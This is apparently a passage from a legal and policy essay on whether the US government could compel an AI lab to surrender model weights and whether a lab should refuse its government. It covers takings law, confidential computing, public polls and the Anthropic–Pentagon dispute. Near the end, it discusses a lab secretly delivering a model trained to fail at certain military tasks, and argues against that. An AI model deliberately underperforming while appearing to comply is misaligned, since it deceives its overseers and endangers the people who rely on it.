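The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but does not itself authorize officials to take anything. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so without a statute. The Defense Production Act included a procedure for requisitioning property, but Truman's lawyers called it too slow. Congress let the title containing that procedure expire in 1953.

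The Selective Service Act of 1948, a related law still in force, lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. Refusal is also a felony punishable by up to three years in prison. But the law covers only articles that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, so a model that millions of people use at work is unlikely to qualify.

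Congress could pass a law to requisition AI models, which would leave a lab little to contest except the price. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property for which the government may owe compensation. It also held that an owner who can sue for payment usually cannot get an injunction to stop the taking.

Compensation would be hard to calculate. Courts base it on the owner's loss, regardless of the government's gain, and a lab that gives up a copy can still sell access to the model. The lab could claim compensation for lost government business, and perhaps more. After the Army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled that the owner could be paid for lost customers as well as for the use of the building. The lab's greatest potential loss would come if someone stole the government's copy, and a court would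 have to value that risk before anyone knew whether a theft would happen.

### What remains of Apple's arguments

Apple said that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the FBI's software. Copying a model's weights would take far less work. For example, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fill 2 terabytes, which a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would copy in about 27 minutes. Even if an engineer spent a whole day preparing and checking the copy, that would be under 2 percent of the labor in Apple's lowest estimate.

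Security measures could slow the copying. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so it could detect a theft before the transfer finished. At a hundredth of the speed in the example, the copy would take nearly two days. But a lab can lift its own limit, so a judge would probably not count the delay as a burden.

The burden argument becomes stronger if the government also wants help running the model. In the example, the government would need at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each only to hold the weights, plus software to serve answers. A court order might require the lab's engineers to install the system, fix it and deliver every later version. That would begin to resemble the standing department that Apple feared it would have to create.

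Compelled speech is a weaker argument for a lab than it was for Apple, which would have had to write and sign new code. Copying an existing file does not require a lab to say anything, though the lab could argue that the weights are expression. An order to retrain a model would raise a more serious question. Rozenshtein notes that if training choices are like an editor's, forcing a lab to remove limits would make it express values it rejects, but courts have not settled whether they are. A lab could also use the First Amendment by showing that officials had demanded its weights to punish it for criticizing them. Anthropic won in San Francisco with a similar argument.

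Loss of secrecy is a better argument. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but that does not prevent theft. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and criminals soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A second copy of the weights would give spies another target. A judge might accept this as a reason for strict storage rules or for inspection at the lab, but not as a reason to refuse altogether.

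Customers' privacy, which was central for Yahoo and Microsoft, matters less here. A lab normally stores customers' conversations separately from the weights, so a copy of the weights would not include the stored conversations. But models memorize some of their training text, and researchers have extracted names and contact details from them. The privacy objection is therefore stronger if the lab trained the model on customers' chats, or if a business paid for a version trained on its own files.

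### Why technical inability is hard for a lab

Apple could make itself unable to open customers' iPhones because it doesn't need the data on them, but a lab that sells answers from its own servers needs its model's weights whenever the model is running. To produce each word, the lab's chips multiply numbers that represent the text by the weights, so the weights must be in the chips' memory in usable form. Engineers also need the weights to test the model, fix it and train its successor.

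Encrypting the stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk, but the lab still has to decrypt them to serve customers. A lab could publish the weights so that nobody would need to demand them, but that would also give them to every other government. It could delete them and close the product, as Levison closed Lavabit, but deleting them after a demand for evidence could lead to prosecution for obstruction, with up to 20 years in prison.

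### Partial protections

A lab can divide the key that decrypts its stored weights among several people. In a common scheme, software splits the key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it, while two reveal nothing about it. This stops one frightened or disloyal employee from handing over the weights alone. It protects much less against a court order, because a court can make the company instruct all five holders to cooperate. Splitting the key also gives limited protection while the model is running, because servers already hold the weights in decrypted form.

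Putting some of the shares abroad would be risky. American judges do not punish people for failing to follow an order they cannot follow, but they are skeptical when someone has made it impossible to comply. Stephan Lawrence, a bankrupt trader, had moved millions of dollars into an offshore trust and said he could not get the money back. A court jailed him for contempt for more than six years.

Hardware-protected computing, often called confidential computing, keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. It works roughly as follows:

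1. The chip measures the software it is about to run and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. A server that holds the decryption key checks the report against a list of approved software.
3. If the software is on the list, the server releases the key to the chip, which decrypts the weights inside the protected area.
4. The owner of the machine sees the encrypted weights and the model's answers, but not the weights in readable form.

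This can protect a lab from a cloud provider or a burglar, but it protects less against a court order to the lab itself, because the lab decides which software to approve. A judge could order it to approve a program that exports the weights, much as Magistrate Judge Pym ordered Apple to sign a weaker operating system. A lab could build a system that never exports weights, but it would then struggle to make backups or move the model to newer chips. A government could also seize a server and try to extract its secret keys. In 2025 researchers extracted such keys from leading protected processors with equipment costing less than $1,000.

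The technology may be more useful as a compromise. A lab could let the government run its model on the government's own protected computers while keeping the weights unreadable. Officials could use the model without being monitored by the lab, and the lab could tell a judge that the government did not need a readable copy of the weights.

Written rules cost less and may help more, because the first hours after a demand matter. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to obey the June export order, and Levison went to an early hearing without a lawyer. A lab can decide in advance who may receive a demand, forbid staff to copy weights on an oral request, and require approval from several executives and outside counsel. It can also draft a request for a restraining order and find lawyers with security clearances. Its government contracts can state that the weights remain its property and that the customer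 may not extract them. These steps would not defeat a valid order, but they would give a judge a better chance to consider the demand before copying began.

### Moving abroad

Keeping the weights on a foreign server would not put them beyond the reach of an American court. Microsoft won its 2016 case over emails stored in Dublin partly because the emails belonged to someone else. Weights are the lab's own property, so a lab would be in the same position as the Swiss trading company Marc Rich & Co., which paid fines of $50,000 a day while it resisted producing its own records.

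A lab would have to move the whole company, and the government could prevent much of that. Sending weights to another country is much closer to an ordinary export than letting foreigners type questions into Fable is. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply, but it could write a similar rule or impose a similar requirement on one company by letter. The government can also restrict exports of the advanced chips the lab would need abroad.

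Proton could rent servers in Germany while the Swiss rules it opposed were still in draft. A leading AI lab depends on enormous data centers, thousands of specialized employees and American investors, so a comparable move would take years. Executives who stayed behind could face contempt or prosecution. The new host country would also have legal powers over the lab, as Apple found in Britain and Durov in France.

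## Should a lab refuse its own elected government?

A lab may have a good legal defense against a demand and still be wrong to refuse it. When Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, much of the public argument was about who has the right to set such limits, whether or not the limits are wise.

### Who decides how a country defends itself

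Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", according to Lawfare. He said that Congress passes laws and agencies obey them, and that he would not let one company add rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even simple-sounding limits need constant interpretation. For example, officers would have to know whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defense. Whoever answers such questions is making military policy, and Luckey wanted voters to be able to remove them.

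The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) replied in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* that Luckey had confused two ideas. Wiblin argued that democracy lets the public choose the leaders who make decisions about defense, but doesn't oblige private people to supply whatever those leaders want on any terms. This answers the charge that refusing a sale is undemocratic well, but it doesn't remove Luckey's practical problem, because a company that sells with conditions gets some say over what those conditions mean. Wiblin accepted that this could be a reasonable ground for the Pentagon to end the contract.

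Michael's appeal to Congress is weaker than it sounds. DefenseScoop (2026) pointed out that the United States relies mainly on Pentagon guidance calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than on statutory limits. So when Hegseth demanded all lawful uses, he was mostly claiming the freedom that Congress had left him. He has a better claim to that freedom than a chief executive does, since he answers to an elected president, but the lack of statutory limits does not require anyone to sell to him.

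Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepted part of each side's case. He wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose the jet's missions, but that companies may also decide whom they deal with and on what terms. In his view, Anthropic could keep its limits, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. He wrote this a week before the deadline and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

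He also asked readers to imagine a more normal administration in 2029 whose supplier, perhaps Elon Musk's xAI, refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thought the president should be free to drop xAI in that case. The example is a useful test of whether readers support a supplier's right to set limits or just like the limits Anthropic chose. But it only supports the government's freedom to change suppliers, which Anthropic had already conceded.

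### A supplier with a veto

The America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in court, objected mainly to a company setting conditions after the military had come to depend on it. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) said that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure". According to Thayer, a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

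At the July hearing in San Francisco, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, linked this to the difficulty of inspecting AI models. According to Parloff, Harlow feared that a future version could contain an undisclosed restriction based on a "corporate moral judgment."

Dependence on a supplier is a real danger in war, but Anthropic's two limits were long-standing, and planners can prepare for a restriction they know about. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company also offered to keep its models available on its proposed terms for as long as required. Wiblin added that the government had since accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. The danger of dependence is a good reason for the Pentagon to prefer a supplier with fewer conditions and to keep a second supplier ready,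 but a much weaker reason to think Anthropic was wrong to have conditions.

### Private power

The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a harsher argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally and argued that no government would let a private company that had developed nuclear weapons dictate terms to its armed forces. If AI becomes that powerful, he concluded, the United States must make Anthropic accept a subservient position, remove Amodei or destroy the company. He conceded that current models do not rival the military, and said he did not want Anthropic destroyed.

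Wiblin replied that Thompson had moved from predicting how powerful states behave to telling everyone else to accept that behavior. He also doubted that fear of private superweapons explained the Pentagon's conduct. Officials with that fear would have tried to control every leading lab, he argued, but the Pentagon had punished one and offered its competitors looser terms.

This is persuasive about the officials' motives, but it doesn't address Thompson's larger worry. A lab with that much power would answer to its owners, its customers and the courts, but voters could not remove its managers. That is a strong argument for laws covering all the leading labs, but a weaker one for removing two limits from one contract. Removing them would let officials do more with AI without giving Congress or voters any more control over the lab.

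The investor Marc Andreessen accused Anthropic's supporters of hypocrisy because many of them had wanted more government control of AI. Wiblin, one of them, answered that a person can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object if the chief demands bribes to reopen them.

### When the law is out of date

In his statement, Amodei gave an example of how a lawful use could be harmful. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may each reveal little into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for a whole population.

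The Pentagon's spokesman had called mass surveillance of Americans illegal. He and Amodei could both be right only if they meant different things by "mass surveillance." Under a contract allowing "all lawful uses," the government's own lawyers would choose the definition.

Thompson shared the concern about surveillance but asked what standard should apply if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He wanted new laws and stronger oversight, because a company that overrides any law it considers outdated has no obvious stopping point. His objection would be decisive if Anthropic had claimed a right to break the law, but it had not, and a law that permits something seldom requires a private company to help with it. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), in a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that a legally permissible use of a tool is not always an appropriate one, and described limits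 like Anthropic's as "caution, not defiance". According to another brief, quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, a company may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, and the Pentagon may decline to buy them.

A more practical objection is that refusal may achieve little. Rozenshtein predicted that the government would get unconstrained AI from someone else, and OpenAI soon made its own agreement. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* reports that the Pentagon had also deployed dozens of models whose weights are public. By refusing, one company may avoid work it thinks is wrong, but it cannot protect the public from that work.

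Supporters can answer that a public refusal forces courts and legislators to deal with the issue, though this is only partly true of the courts. The judges in San Francisco and Washington decided whether the government could penalize Anthropic, not whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance. Congress could answer that second question directly. Rozenshtein suggested that it specify which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the military must report about their use. Such rules would still apply if the military changed suppliers or a new president took office.

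### What the maker knows

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because current models were unreliable, not on principle. He wrote that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

A lab has seen its model fail in training and testing, so its warning deserves weight. But the military runs its own tests and knows more about the conditions in which it will use a weapon. Manufacturers usually state a product's limits and let the buyer decide whether to exceed them. An air force, for example, can load an aircraft beyond the manual's limits in an emergency. Anthropic went further by prohibiting the use it warned about. Its best justification is that the people most at risk from a mistake include civilians, who have no say in the buyer's decision.

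The theologians took a stricter view than Anthropic, whose objection the Pentagon could in principle overcome with good test results. Catholic teaching on just war requires a person to judge whether an attack is proportionate and whether its targets are combatants. The theologians concluded that no fully autonomous lethal weapon could meet this requirement, however accurate it became, so the Pentagon would need a moral argument to persuade them.

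### What Americans told pollsters

Three polls in early 2026 asked Americans whether companies should be able to limit military use of their AI: Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation; a YouGov poll for The Economist (2026); and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Companies may set limits | Military should have full use |
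|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25 | 1,976 adults | 53% | 29% |
| YouGov, March 6–9 | US adults | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | 42% | 17% (another 23% wanted a compromise) |

More people favored the companies in all three polls, though the wording of Morning Consult's question probably increased their support. It mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which most respondents disliked. In the same poll, 56 percent had heard not much or nothing about the dispute.

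Opinion split by party. In YouGov's poll, Democrats favored the companies by 64 to 10 percent, while Republicans favored the military by 47 to 24. When Change Research described the dispute and named Hegseth, 78 percent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62 percent of Republicans sided with Hegseth. In 2016, Pew found almost no difference between the parties over Apple. Some respondents in 2026 may have been judging the administration more than the principle, and their answers could change under a different president.

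Voters agreed more across party lines about compelling AI companies when the question concerned personal data. In a poll of 1,251 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 66 percent of respondents and 52 percent of Republicans said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analyzing Americans' data. When Morning Consult asked more generally about using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, 45 percent were opposed and 35 percent were in favor, while Republicans supported it by 54 to 29 percent.

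Wiblin cited the YouGov result to question whether overriding Anthropic was the democratic choice. A poll gives a company no authority, but these results make it hard to claim that Anthropic was defying the public's wishes. They do not show that people trust AI companies. When Morning Consult asked respondents whom they trusted most on AI decisions, only 14 percent chose the companies, 14 percent chose the military, and 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board. The questions in the table also set companies against the military and did not offer Congress as an answer. In Change Research's poll, many of those who chose "something else" called for congressional oversight.

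Other surveys asked about the uses themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans opposed letting AI select military targets by 51 to 36 percent but split almost evenly on AI surveillance for security purposes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses in every country. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons therefore had broad public support, while opinion on its surveillance limit depends heavily on how the question is worded.

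### Principle or marketing

In 2016 prosecutors acting for the FBI said Apple was resisting a court order out of concern for its business model and marketing. Ten years later *Schneier on Security* made a similar charge against Anthropic, calling Amodei's stance "primarily posturing". It argued that a reputation for defending civil liberties could well be worth more to Anthropic than the contracts it lost. It also noted that Anthropic had chosen to work with the Pentagon and the surveillance company Palantir.

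The accusation that a company put marketing above the law fits Anthropic less well than Apple. Apple was resisting a court order, though it used the procedure the order allowed, while Anthropic faced only a demand to change a contract.

Either refusal could be right even if the motive was commercial, since a company can profit from doing the right thing. But the motive affects how far the public should rely on the company next time, when refusing might lose it customers. Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, Anthropic does sometimes accept a large loss of revenue, though that decision also matched the China policy it had been urging on Washington.

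### Open refusal, defiance and deception

Most of the arguments for Anthropic support only an open refusal followed by litigation. The company announced its limits and its reasons, and after the designation Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company saw "no choice but to challenge it in court." An open refusal gives the government time to find another supplier, and litigation lets a judge decide whether any penalty is lawful. In a brief filed by Gibson Dunn (2026), 149 former judges argued that national security creates no exception to ordinary judicial review. Even Thayer, who sided with the Pentagon, agreed that the government cannot end such review by invoking "national security."

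Defying a final court order is much harder to defend. The former judges' argument favors obedience, because it rests on the courts' authority to say what the law is. Thompson's and Luckey's objections also become much stronger once a company has lost in court. The best case for defiance comes from the theory of civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defended breaking the law in a nearly just society, but only when protesters act publicly against a serious injustice, after normal appeals have failed, and are willing to accept the penalty. An executive who went to jail might meet these conditions, but a company fits them less well, because its shareholders bear the fines and it has far more power than an ordinary protester.

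Anthropic could keep its two limits without defying the courts, even if its request for a rehearing fails. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company but did not order Anthropic to supply Claude on other terms.

Secret non-compliance means pretending to obey, for example by delivering a model that the lab has trained to fail at certain military tasks. None of the arguments for refusal supports this. Officials cannot choose another supplier if they don't know they need one, no judge can review the lab's reasons, and soldiers may rely on a system that its maker has deliberately weakened. It would also prove Harlow's fears justified. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, relied on the difference between open refusal and sabotage when he told Judge Lin that a real saboteur would promise anything and then do the damage, instead of taking a public stand on usage restrictions.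 By the same reasoning, a lab that trains a model to refuse certain requests should tell the customer.

### Selling, building and surrendering

A lab needs the least justification for declining to sell, because either side is normally free to walk away from a contract. Its case is weaker if the government has no other supplier. Anthropic could not deny the Pentagon advanced AI because OpenAI was ready to replace it, but a lab far ahead of its competitors would have something much closer to the veto that Luckey described.

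A company may also refuse to build something on grounds of conscience, because its employees would have to do work they think is wrong. This was part of Apple's complaint in 2016. It applies less clearly to Anthropic's refusal because, according to Harlow, the Pentagon never asked for a special model and wanted only to use the existing one without Anthropic's restrictions. The objection would apply more clearly to an order to retrain Claude. Even then, it belongs most naturally to individual engineers, and a company might be able to give the work to colleagues who don't share it.

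If a valid law requires a lab to surrender a copy of a model's weights, neither freedom of contract nor conscience is a strong reason to refuse. Copying takes little work and the government can pay for it, so the lab would have to object to the consequences, such as theft of the government's copy or official use without any outside check. These risks are serious, but judging them is partly a public decision, and the lab has a commercial interest in the answer. Thompson's worry about private power also applies most strongly here, because the lab would be claiming sole control of a system that it says is too dangerous to share with its own government. The lab would have a better case if it offered another way to meet the government's need, such as supervised use on secure computers, and if officials were relying on an old statute that Congress had not written with AI in mind. If Congress passed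 a law specifically requiring labs to hand over their weights, with safeguards and compensation, a lab could still challenge it under the Constitution, but it could no longer say that elected representatives had left the matter undecided.
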